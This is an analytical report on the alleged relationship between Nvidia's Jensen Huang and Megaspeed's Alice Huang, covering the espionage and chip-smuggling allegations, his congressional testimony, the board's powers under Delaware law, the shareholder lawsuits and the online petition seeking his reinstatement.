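Hardly anyone with direct knowledge has said publicly that Huang's relationship with Alice Huang got Megaspeed its chips. Members of Congress have mostly raised the possibility by asking questions. A shareholder's lawsuit against Huang and other Nvidia officers and directors cites statements about Megaspeed, but so far it contains only allegations.

Huang could have helped Megaspeed in several ways, though no published evidence shows that he did any of the following. As chief executive, he could have moved the company up the queue for Nvidia's best GPUs, which was valuable because they were scarce in 2023 and 2024. He could also have discouraged his staff from asking awkward questions about Megaspeed, or warned Alice Huang about an investigation.

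The known timing counts somewhat against the idea that Chinese intelligence placed her near Jensen Huang to get chips for Megaspeed. Megaspeed had been an Nvidia partner since 2023, but her reported contact with a Ministry of State Security officer began in early 2025, about six months before Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. The contact also seems to have continued for months after Alice Huang left Megaspeed. This fits better with the task reported by the *New York Times*, which was to learn about Jensen Huang and his views on China. However, she may have been in contact with the ministry before the period that the intelligence reports cover.

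Nvidia also put her company on the "no sell" list while, by most accounts, she and Huang were still in touch. If the relationship had protected Megaspeed, that protection ended when federal investigators asked for Nvidia's records.

It is even harder to show that she influenced Huang's opinions. He already had an obvious reason to favour selling chips to China, because Nvidia would earn a lot of money from it.

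Gooding reports in *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’* that Blanche said on 24 November that federal agencies had reached a "collective consensus" that the alleged affair had created no national security risk. The basis for this consensus is unclear. An affair with a suspected agent of a foreign power would normally count as a risk even if it caused no harm, so Blanche may have meant that the agencies knew of no harm.

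### The December testimony

The Republican leaders of three House committees asked Huang to explain himself in early November. Two of the committees questioned him on 1 December, for nearly 12 hours according to NPR and nearly 11 according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Intelligence Committee had pulled out the day before. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said it would handle the classified side of the inquiry and question Huang separately (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the public needed the information. The 253-page transcript is unlikely to settle whether Alice Huang was a spy, because the best evidence is presumably classified.

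Jensen Huang said in his opening statement that he had never given Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information, as CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* reports. He also said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws.

Committee staff asked Huang whether she had ever had unmonitored access to his phone or laptop. "I don't believe so," he answered. They then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in or left a room where she could have reached his devices, and he said yes, according to Prokerala's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the devices held company data and that the room was in Shanghai.

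This shows that she had an opportunity, but not that she took it. A locked, encrypted phone is hard to search while its owner is in the shower, though easier for someone who has seen the owner enter the passcode. Chinese intelligence would not have needed Alice Huang's help to get into a room in Shanghai, which is why many companies give staff blank devices for trips to China. Jensen Huang's answer is worrying mostly because he ran one of the world's most obvious espionage targets and apparently took its data there anyway.

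He was also unsure which security clearance he held, saying, "I'm not certain, sir," and did not know which agency had granted it. Asked whether he had an active clearance during the affair, he said, "I believe so." He could not recall telling the government about his contact with Alice Huang.

This may be the most awkward part of the transcript for Huang. US rules require people with security clearances to report continuing intimate relationships with foreign citizens, so that security officers can judge whether someone could use them as leverage. If Huang held a clearance, he very likely had to report this relationship, whether or not the woman was a spy. Breaking that rule usually puts a person's clearance at risk rather than leading to prosecution.

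According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang also said that nobody had given him a defence briefing and that he knew nothing about the Ministry of State Security or the Chinese laws that require citizens to help it. Many American executives could say the same, but it is more surprising from someone who had done business in China for decades and lobbied on US policy towards it.

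The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that after repeated questions Huang declined to repeat his earlier denials of chip smuggling and accepted that there was evidence of it. This was about smuggling in general, and the committee does not say he admitted anything about Megaspeed. He claimed to lack basic knowledge of that company. He had discussed it with Teter but did not recall the details. He denied knowing Kang Wei, and he did not know whether Nvidia was helping Chinese developers train models on its Blackwell chips.

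Altogether he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or about once per page of transcript. The count is weak evidence on its own, because lawyers advise witnesses under oath not to guess, and a hostile questioner can raise the total by asking about the same subject repeatedly. It's more useful to look at what he had forgotten. Few people would remember every customer meeting from 2023, but a person who told the government about an affair with a foreign executive would probably remember doing so.

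Huang also said he routinely deletes his messages, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He may have started doing this for ordinary reasons, but it makes his account harder to check for Congress and for Joon H. Kim's inquiry on behalf of the board. Investigators would probably have to rely largely on copies held by the people he wrote to.

The committees had scheduled an interview with Teter for 2 December, but their release two days later covers only Huang's interview. Teter may be the more informative witness about Megaspeed, since he reportedly dealt with the investigators himself.

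Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators asked him about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents. He also treated smuggling and remote access as parts of one problem, and complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

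### An intelligence operation, a failure of enforcement or an unproved charge

Michael McCaul, a Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has gone further than most officials. Stanciuc reports that he called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage" and said President Trump's push to reinstate him was itself a national security risk.

The current chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, are more careful. They accuse Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security and say he needs to understand the threat of Chinese espionage. They portray him as careless around people who may have been spying, but do not accuse him of helping those people.

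McCaul's phrase does not fit what the public knows about Jensen Huang. Espionage generally means gathering or passing on secrets for a foreign power, and there is no public evidence that he gave Alice Huang any secrets. The phrase might fit her conduct if the unnamed officials are right.

"Willful blindness" fits better, and it could have legal consequences. Under US export rules, a seller "knows" that its goods will be diverted if it is aware of a high probability that they will be, and investigators can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided the facts. If Nvidia employees had good reasons to suspect Megaspeed before June 2025 and chose not to look, the company could be liable even if no one there was ever told about a diversion. But the excerpts that the chairmen highlight mainly show how little Huang knew, not that he deliberately avoided finding out.

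Some Democrats are more interested in the government's conduct. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said at the hearing that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with". She wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of national security.

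This reading has the best support in the public record, and it does not depend on whether Alice Huang was a spy. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, yet Nvidia apparently kept Megaspeed as a customer until June 2025. The department then took 17 more months to blacklist it. 吳 notes that the *Financial Times* and others reported that Commerce had been slow to do so. If Megaspeed was dishonest, it would have had plenty of time to move chips.

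The Commerce Department has a partial defence for waiting to blacklist Megaspeed. A company learns that the government is suspicious when it is blacklisted, and investigators may want to gather evidence first. Nvidia's own ban had also cut off Megaspeed's main source of new chips. But by the autumn of 2025 Commerce agents had inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, so Megaspeed already knew it was under suspicion. It is hard to see what the government gained by waiting another year.

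Warren's criticism of Huang is less well supported. She accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China. He has retreated from his earlier denials of smuggling, but to show that he lied, she would need evidence that he knew those denials were false when he made them.

The Select Committee's summary of the interview offers a better argument for stronger rules. According to the summary, Huang would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal. The committee took this as a lack of concern for human rights. His position also means that the US government cannot expect Nvidia under his leadership to refuse many customers it can legally serve.

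*How the Alice Huang case fits the US China chip cold war* (Gupta, 2026), published on 9 November, treats the espionage claims as unproven and places them within a longer contest in which the US and Chinese governments have acted against each other's chip industries. That was sensible the day after Huang's apology, and later reporting has only partly weakened it. There are now dates for the alleged contact with Chinese intelligence, but still no document, named witness or charge. Such caution is less persuasive about the chips, because several government departments have put their suspicions in writing.

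Blanche has officially supported the sceptical view, at least about Huang. On 6 December he said there was "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). The weight of that statement depends on how thoroughly his department had investigated. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Justice Department had conducted no formal investigation of Huang, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). The criminal investigation of Megaspeed could still turn up evidence about Nvidia, its largest supplier. Blanche has allowed for that, saying that anyone at Nvidia found to have committed a crime would face charges, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower", according to Ma's *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (2026).

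## Who can remove or restore a chief executive

Nvidia's board could dismiss Huang or reinstate him at a day's notice, without giving a reason. Prosecutors and congressional committees could investigate him, but they had no power over his appointment. Anyone who wanted him to return had to persuade a majority of the directors or replace them.

### The vote arithmetic

Nvidia's bylaws, last amended in March 2024, set out the board's powers (Nvidia, 2024). BamSEC's *NVIDIA Corporation*, an index of the company's filings, listed no newer version as of August 2026.

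Under the bylaws, officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", and a majority of the directors in office can remove any of them at any time, with or without cause. The board had 11 directors, so removal required six votes. Huang was one of the 11, and the other ten counted as independent. The removal clause does not stop a chief executive who sits on the board from voting on his own dismissal, so if Huang had voted to stay, six of the other ten would have had to vote against him. A director's absence would in effect have helped him, because the required majority is of all directors in office.

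The directors could have acted without a meeting only if all of them, including Huang, had agreed in writing. They met on 11 November and accepted his resignation, effective that day, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's Form 8-K.

Huang's departure left ten directors. The quorum, or minimum attendance for a valid vote, is a majority of the seats the board has fixed. It is unclear whether the board cut its seats from 11 to ten when he left, but the quorum is six either way.

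The board could make Huang chief executive again by a majority vote of the directors present, so four votes would have been enough at a meeting of only six. Returning him to the board required a majority of all ten directors in office, or six votes. The board was unlikely to restore a founder on four votes while its other members were absent, so in practice he needed six votes for either position.

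Huang therefore needed the support of one more director to return than he would have needed to stay. If five of the other ten directors had backed him on 11 November, he could have kept his job, because his opponents would have been one vote short. A week later, five supporters would have produced only a tie, and Kress would have remained in charge.

The board could also change its mind quickly. The chair, the chief executive, the president or any two directors can call a board meeting with 24 hours' notice, and directors can attend by phone. Jones said on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but that statement had no legal force. Two directors who disagreed could have called a meeting for the next day and asked for a new vote.

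### Why courts defer to directors

Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists the company as a Delaware corporation and includes no proposal to reincorporate in another state. Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing the company and lets the bylaws determine how the company chooses its officers.

Delaware judges rarely second-guess a board's decision to remove or restore a chief executive. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. To overturn a decision, a shareholder has to rebut that presumption, not just show that the decision was bad. One way is to show that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome.

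The rule protected Nvidia's directors whether they reinstated Huang or refused to. They could reasonably have refused because they no longer trusted him, or reinstated him because they thought nobody else could run the company as well.

Directors who decide in a hurry have less protection. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for approving its sale at a two-hour meeting without studying the price. Nvidia's directors seem to have had this risk in mind on 23 November. In its announcement, Nvidia mentioned a series of meetings with Huang and input from senior government officials, which would help the directors argue later that they had informed themselves. That argument is weaker because the board's own investigation was still going on.

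Challengers could also cite friendship, because Delaware courts can consider personal ties when judging a director's independence. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who had been the chairman's close friend for fifty years and depended on him for his livelihood. Two of Nvidia's independent directors, Jones and the investor Tench Coxe, have served since 1993, the year Huang co-founded the company. But ordinary friendship is seldom enough, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature gave many directors of listed companies a strong presumption of impartiality if their boards had classified them as independent.

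### The duty to watch for legal trouble

The business judgment rule covers directors' decisions, but directors can also be held liable for failing to pay attention. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (2026), by Tian and Yale's Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, applies this idea to Nvidia. It relies on *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware ruling under which directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of the business, or if they consciously ignore warning signs.

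Two later cases involved the first kind of failure. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no board-level system for overseeing food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the lawsuit against its directors settled for $237.5 million.

Nvidia's directors are in a better position than that. A board committee was responsible for overseeing trade compliance, and the subject was on its agenda in the financial year that ended in January 2026. But the committee met only three times that year and had many other duties, from recruiting directors to climate policy. Jones was one of its five members. Nvidia also had no chief compliance officer, which is surprising for a company with so much revenue that depends on export rules.

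A plaintiff would therefore do better to argue that the directors ignored warnings. The *New York Times* wrote about Megaspeed in October 2025, and in May 2026 Culper Research alleged that Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had "uncomfortably close ties". Tian asks who carried out the review that cleared Megaspeed, whether it went to the independent directors or only to management, and whether any director knew of the relationship. These questions matter because the directors' liability would depend on what they knew and what they did about it.

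A court can hold directors liable for failing to monitor the company only if it finds bad faith, so the same article goes too far when it says that directors must watch even for unforeseeable risks. Directors who asked about Megaspeed and received a false but plausible answer would probably not have acted in bad faith. The judge in *Caremark* thought that failure-to-monitor claims might be the hardest kind in corporate law to win.

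In January 2023, a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers, meaning senior executives. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their areas of responsibility and must report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so the duty covers all of it.

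On that reasoning, a chief executive could breach his duties if he knew that a large customer was under investigation and hid from the board a close personal tie to the person running it. No court has found that Huang did this. The reports about him and two Nvidia employees describe relationships, not harassment, so the harassment claims in the McDonald's case are a poor match.

In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warning signs, even if imperfectly. The claim against Fairhurst then failed on procedural grounds. The directors' dismissal from the case gave Nvidia's directors a reason to be seen to act. When they reinstated Huang, they also announced a new committee on national security and export controls and a search for a chief compliance officer. They would now find it much harder to plead ignorance if they ignored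 another warning.

### How other boards handled relationships with staff

Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in June 2018 after the company learned of his past consensual relationship with an employee. Intel barred all managers from relationships with their direct or indirect reports, and investigators had confirmed that he broke the rule. Intel's directors had an easier decision than Nvidia's, whose code of conduct only tells employees to avoid conflicts of interest.

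The problem at BP, an English company not subject to Delaware law, was disclosure. In 2022 the board investigated an anonymous tip about relationships between Bernard Looney, its chief executive, and colleagues. He disclosed a small number of past relationships and gave assurances about his conduct, and he stayed. More allegations followed in 2023. He resigned that September, accepting that he had not been fully transparent, and in December the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it. He lost up to £32.4 million in pay and shares.

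Nvidia's directors presumably most wanted to avoid the mistake McDonald's made when it acted after a short inquiry that relied partly on its chief executive's own account. In November 2019 McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook over a consensual relationship with an employee and let him keep a large severance package. The following year it found evidence of sexual relationships with three more employees and sued him. Easterbrook eventually apologised and returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

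None of these companies took its chief executive back. But Krzanich, Looney and Easterbrook were career managers. Intel and BP each made the finance chief interim chief executive and later made the appointment permanent. Nvidia's board also made its finance chief, Kress, interim chief executive. The best-known reversal, OpenAI's in 2023, did not involve a relationship with an employee. Governance experts quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* thought rehiring Huang damaged the Nvidia board's credibility.

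### What shareholders could do

Nvidia's shareholders elect all of its directors every year, but the board chooses the chief executive. To force Huang's return, shareholders would have had to change the board first.

Shareholders had re-elected Huang and the nine other nominees in June 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. The board appointed the eleventh director, Suzanne Nora Johnson, who joined in July. Shareholders would next vote regularly at the 2027 meeting, and those who wanted to nominate their own candidates had to give notice between 24 February and 26 March 2027.

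An Nvidia bylaw lets an investor who has held at least 3% of the shares for three years place up to two board candidates on the company's own ballot. Huang, who held around 3.6%, might have been able to use it, but he could not have nominated himself because the candidates must be independent. He would also have had to state that he did not intend to influence control of the company, which would have been hard to reconcile with his attempt to regain it.

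Shareholders who did not want to wait until 2027 could demand a special meeting if together they had owned 15% of the voting power for at least a year. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Proxy filing summary* confirms that this threshold still applied in 2026. Nvidia had about 24.2 billion shares that spring, so they would have needed 3.6 billion shares, worth about $600 billion. Huang's own shares would have made up about a quarter of that.

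At such a meeting, shareholders could remove directors, but only with a large majority:

| Shareholder action | Support needed | Approximate number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Call a special meeting | 15% of voting power, held for a year | 3.6 billion |
| Remove a director with cause | More than 50% of voting power | 12.1 billion |
| Remove a director without cause | Two-thirds of voting power | 16.1 billion |

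These percentages are of all shares, not just those voted, so a shareholder who doesn't vote helps the directors. A court might have struck down the two-thirds rule, as a Delaware judge did with a similar bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem in 2017. But Nvidia also has supermajority rules in its charter, which are easier to defend.

Nvidia's board tried to abolish the remaining supermajority rules in 2025. The proposal won the support of 65% of all shares, just short of the two-thirds it needed, according to a statement by the shareholder John Chevedden in the 2026 notice. Chevedden proposed abolishing the rules again in June 2026. The board opposed his proposal as repetitive, and shareholders approved it, but the vote was not binding.

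Even if shareholders had removed directors, they might not have got the replacements they wanted, because the bylaws let the remaining directors fill vacancies unless they decide to let shareholders do so. Shareholders also have to act at a meeting and cannot use written consent. To demand a meeting, they must first request a record date, which determines who may join the demand. The board can take ten days to respond to that request and can then schedule the meeting up to 90 days after it sets the date. Huang was out of office for 11 days, so these powers were much too slow to matter directly.

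Large investors have more influence when they speak to directors directly. In autumn 2025 Nvidia consulted institutions that together owned 34% of its shares. If several of them had told a director that they wanted Huang back, or wanted him gone, the director would have had to consider the next board election. By 1 December Semafor had reported that Nvidia might add or replace directors, according to *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026). The board can add a seat and fill it by itself, as it did for Nora Johnson.

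### The lawsuits

A shareholder filed a proposed class action against Nvidia and Huang, apparently on Monday 9 November, the day after his apology. The plaintiff alleges that Nvidia misled investors about national security concerns and the risks to its reputation, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. *NVIDIA shareholders are suing the company and CEO Jensen Huang* (Washenko, 2026) probably describes the same case.

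In this kind of class action, investors seek money for themselves, claiming that false statements inflated the price they paid for shares. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors or officers on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages. Steve Schnipper filed a derivative suit on 18 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) reports that the defendants include Huang, Kress and current and former directors. Schnipper alleges that Nvidia's public filings and proxy statements, the documents it sends shareholders before they vote, were false or misleading about Megaspeed.

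Normally the board decides whether a company should sue. A shareholder can bypass the board only by showing that at least half of the directors could not consider the question impartially. Nvidia had ten directors on the day Schnipper sued, so he would probably have to show this for five of them. If he had waited until Huang was back on the board, the number would have been six.

Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* covers an investor's suit in California federal court. It is unclear whether this is a separate suit. The investor accuses Nvidia's directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair. The size of the sales proves little, since executives at large companies often sell shares under plans they set up months in advance. The plaintiff would have to show that particular people traded on information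 the public lacked.

Shareholders can also ask for company records before they sue. Delaware law lets them inspect board minutes and documents given to directors if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some credible evidence to justify it. They usually make the demand in a private letter, so the public may not hear of it unless the company refuses and the shareholder goes to court. Such a demand could worry Nvidia's directors more than the first complaints, because the minutes would show whether they had ever discussed Megaspeed.

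None of this was likely to produce a judgment soon. An investor lawsuit against Huang and Nvidia over statements from 2017 and 2018 had taken eight years to reach a settlement. The investors asked a court to approve the $290 million deal on 24 November, the day after Huang's reinstatement, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by their law firm, BLB&G.

### Petitioners and the president

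A petition has no standing under Nvidia's bylaws, however many people sign it. Signers who own shares could demand a meeting, but only by submitting the formal requests and proof of ownership that the bylaws require. Employees and customers have no vote unless they own shares, but they can give directors reasons to change their minds by threatening to quit or to buy elsewhere.

The president has no vote either, and no general power to appoint or dismiss the head of a private company. But he has authority over the officials who grant export licences, the prosecutors who investigate smuggling and the agencies that sign federal contracts. The government also decides who may hold a security clearance. If the Commerce Department had become stricter about licences, Nvidia would have had little chance of challenging it successfully in court, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions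 from the usual judicial review.

The directors could lawfully consider what the president wanted. If they honestly believed that defying him would lose Nvidia licences worth billions of dollars, the business judgment rule would probably protect a decision to comply. But they had to make that judgment themselves and could not simply let the White House choose the chief executive.

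## The petition to bring Huang back

When Nvidia's directors refused to reinstate Huang on 17 November, a petition to bring him back had been online for four days and had about 180,000 names on it. It was hard to ignore, although it could not bind the directors.

### Who started it

The petition was an open letter on a website called "Stand with Jensen". It began to circulate on social media on Friday 13 November, the day after Huang left. Winkler (2026) reports in *The Campaign to Bring Back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* that an Nvidia employee built the site with Replit, a service for making and running software with the help of AI.

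The campaign did not name its organisers. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that it described itself as an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither the company nor Huang had endorsed it. Employees who campaign against a board decision have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, but the anonymity left outsiders with only the campaign's word that Huang had no part in it.

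### What it asked for

"We demand the NVIDIA Board Bring Jensen Back," the organisers wrote on the site, as quoted by Pearl (2026), in *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement*. The letter itself was more qualified. According to Evertiq, it asked the board to:

- reinstate Huang while an independent investigation established the facts, unless the board could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests;
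- disclose the investigation's scope, independence and expected timeline;
- give Huang a chance to respond before it made a final decision;
- explain its concerns publicly, along with the evidence for them.

The Straits Times describes the condition slightly differently, saying Huang would stay in charge until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure served the company. Under either version, Huang would return by default and the directors would have to publicly justify keeping him out, which Nvidia's bylaws did not require them to do.

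The organisers accepted that Huang was still accountable after 33 years in charge, according to The New Indian Express's *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026). One organiser told Business Insider that the campaign did not assume what the inquiry would find.

Their main demand would still have caused a practical problem. If the investigation had taken six months, Joon H. Kim, the board's investigator, would have spent that time interviewing Nvidia employees about the man who set their pay. Companies often avoid this by putting an executive on leave, which holds the job open while keeping the executive away from the witnesses. The letter's supporters could have asked for that instead.

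The investors Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management wrote to the board on 13 November, asking it to follow a "deliberate process" and not to rush needlessly to replace Huang before all the facts were known. They wanted his return to remain possible but did not insist on it. Their request was easier for the board to accept than a demand for his return, because Kress could run the company in the meantime. Baker also signed the petition.

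### The complaint about due process

The organisers wrote that they were "concerned that Jensen was removed without meaningful due process". In law, due process is the fair procedure a government must follow before it punishes someone. A private company owes its chief executive no such procedure unless his contract provides for it, so the phrase is best read as a complaint about fairness.

The petition has some merit as a complaint about fairness. The directors parted with Huang two days after announcing that they had hired Kim, who could not have found out much by then. They did not explain why they had stopped waiting for Kim.

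The directors answered that they had not removed anyone. Jones told investors on 17 November that the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation". This is formally correct, but it does not make the process any fairer if Huang resigned because the directors would otherwise have dismissed him.

Huang had some opportunity to give his side, since he was a director and Nvidia's general counsel had asked him about Alice Huang. It is less clear whether he had a proper chance to respond to the report about the vice-president, which appeared only hours before the board met.

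Nvidia's independent directors had announced Kim's appointment three days before the petition appeared, but some coverage gives the impression that the petitioners were asking for an investigation that did not yet exist. EconoTimes' *Musk Joins Petition Urging Nvidia to Restore Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), for example, says that the letter "asks for an independent investigation into the allegations". The request for a scope and a timeline was the most reasonable part of the letter, because the directors had said so little about Kim's task. The board could have met most of that request in a paragraph.

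### The complaint about evidence

The letter's other main argument was that nobody had shown the organisers evidence that "the woman at the centre of this controversy was a spy". The public had seen no such evidence.

However, the directors had never said that Alice Huang was a spy, so the organisers were arguing against a claim the board had not made to justify its decision. Jensen Huang's reported relationship with a subordinate and his earlier denials about Alice Huang would matter just as much if she had never spoken to an intelligence officer.

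The organisers also set a high standard of proof. "Suspicion or association alone is not a sufficient basis for ending Jensen's leadership," they wrote. A board can reasonably act on a serious risk that it can't prove, because it has to decide soon whom to trust with the company's secrets. The organisers' standard would be better suited to a criminal court.

The directors were partly to blame for this confusion, because both critics and defenders of their decision had to guess at the reasons for it. George (2026), in the *Fortune* commentary *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets*, argued that the board had recognized "a national security problem it had been negligent on". That may be right, but it would strengthen the petitioners' case for demanding an explanation, since shareholders would want to know what the problem was.

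### How the site collected names

By Friday afternoon so many people were trying to sign that the site was overloaded. Somebody texted Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, to ask for help. He looked at the code and found that the site could accept only 200 signatures a minute, far fewer than people were submitting. Masad lifted the limit and added a Captcha, a test meant to tell humans from automated programs.

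A Captcha does not stop people from signing with a false name or job. According to Pearl, Business Insider found that the signers included "Tim Cruise, Hollywood actor" and a "Xi Jingping". The campaign said it was using AI and human moderators to remove fake signatures. Joke names are easy to find and delete, but an invented senior engineer with an ordinary name would be much harder to spot.

More seriously, Winkler reports that some people, including prominent Nvidia employees, found their names on the petition although they had not signed it. The campaign's list is therefore weak evidence that any particular person supported Huang, unless that person confirmed it elsewhere.

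Signers also described their own connection to Nvidia, and the site carried a notice that nobody had verified these descriptions. The campaign said it was working on a way to confirm which signers were employees. It could have emailed a link to each person's company address, but some employees might not have wanted a record of the petition in Nvidia's mail system. It is unclear whether the campaign ever introduced a check.

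### The count

Published totals differ widely because the number of signers was rising so fast. Fathima Zahra H's *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return* gives one of the earliest, more than 43,000. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) gives the total for Saturday afternoon. The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026) and Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026) give later figures, and Lilly's is the highest in the table.

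| Date (US time) | Names | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 14 November | More than 43,000 | Fathima Zahra H |
| 14 November, afternoon | More than 115,000 | Inquisitr, citing TechCrunch |
| 14 November, evening | 133,326 | The New Indian Express |
| 15 November, afternoon | 154,671 | Pearl |
| 15 November, evening | More than 158,000 | The Straits Times |
| 16 November, morning | 175,000 | Winkler |
| 16 November | 177,000 | EconoTimes, citing Al Jazeera |
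| 16 November | More than 179,000 | Lilly |

All of these numbers come from the campaign's own counter, and some articles used outdated figures. MIT Technology Review was still reporting more than 115,000 signatures on Monday 16 November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Petition to Reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The counter had passed that number two days earlier.

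Almost two-thirds of the 179,000 signatures came in by Saturday afternoon, about a day after the petition began to spread. Online petitions normally follow this pattern because the people who care most sign first.

The New Indian Express breaks down the 133,326 names on the site that Saturday evening. They included 72,265 self-described shareholders (54%), 6,667 current employees (5%) and 1,251 former employees. The other 53,143 stated no such tie to Nvidia.

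By Sunday afternoon the site listed 81,893 shareholders, but they probably did not own much of Nvidia. To demand a special meeting, they would have needed 15% of the company. That is an average of about 44,000 shares each, worth more than $7 million, which is far more than a typical small investor owns.

### What 10,000 employees would mean

Staff signatures mattered more to the board than the total number of signatures, because Nvidia can't design chips without its engineers. By the evening of 15 November, more than 7,500 signers had registered as current employees, which the campaign put at about 18% of Nvidia's roughly 42,000 staff. On 20 November, the headline of Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 'employees' seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave the number as 10,000, with "employees" in quotation marks. That would be about 24% of the workforce.

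If most of those 10,000 signatures were genuine, the number is impressive, because employees rarely contradict their board in public. The full count would be nearly a quarter of Nvidia's employees, all signing within a week. Even if a third of the signatures were false, about one employee in six would have signed.

The petition doesn't show that most employees wanted Huang back. About 32,000 did not sign. Some of them may have agreed with the letter but disliked petitions or worried about annoying the board, and others may have been glad to see him go. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* notes in its headline that not all of Nvidia's staff supported his return.

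Employees who thought Huang might return also had an incentive to sign the letter and to avoid criticising him openly, since he might soon be in charge of their pay again. No petition to keep him out gained comparable attention. The letter asked for a fair hearing as well as reinstatement, so some people may have signed mainly for the hearing.

The directors would have learned much more from an anonymous staff survey than from the petition. They could at least have compared the names on the petition with Nvidia's staff directory, which journalists could not do, though a match would not have proved that the employee had signed. They could also consider what staff said at the company meeting on 18 November.

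### The prominent backers

Elon Musk gave the campaign much of its early publicity. He wrote on X on 13 November that a petition was under way and that he was signing it. He did not make clear which petition he meant (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*, 2026), but the campaign then told its followers that it was this one.

Winkler says Masad, Baker, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, Shopify chief executive Tobias Lütke and Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney are also confirmed signatories. The site also listed YouTube co-founder Steve Chen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Kalanick wrote that Huang had erred but had done nothing that justified separating him from his company.

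Several of the backers stood to gain from Huang's return. Baker's firm owned Nvidia shares. Musk's companies train AI models on Nvidia's chips, and on 14 November he warned that many of Huang's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". He predicted that some of those deals would be lost without Huang. Pearl interprets this as Musk's fear of losing scarce chips that Huang had promised him. Evertiq thinks Musk meant Nvidia's deals with its own suppliers, which seems the more natural reading because he was praising Huang's management of the supply chain. Either way, a large customer would have had reason to worry.

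Musk may well have known about some informal deals, but he gave no examples. Nvidia had also disclosed $390 billion in supply commitments, and companies do not normally report informal deals as commitments. Any informal deals were presumably in addition to a very large number of written ones.

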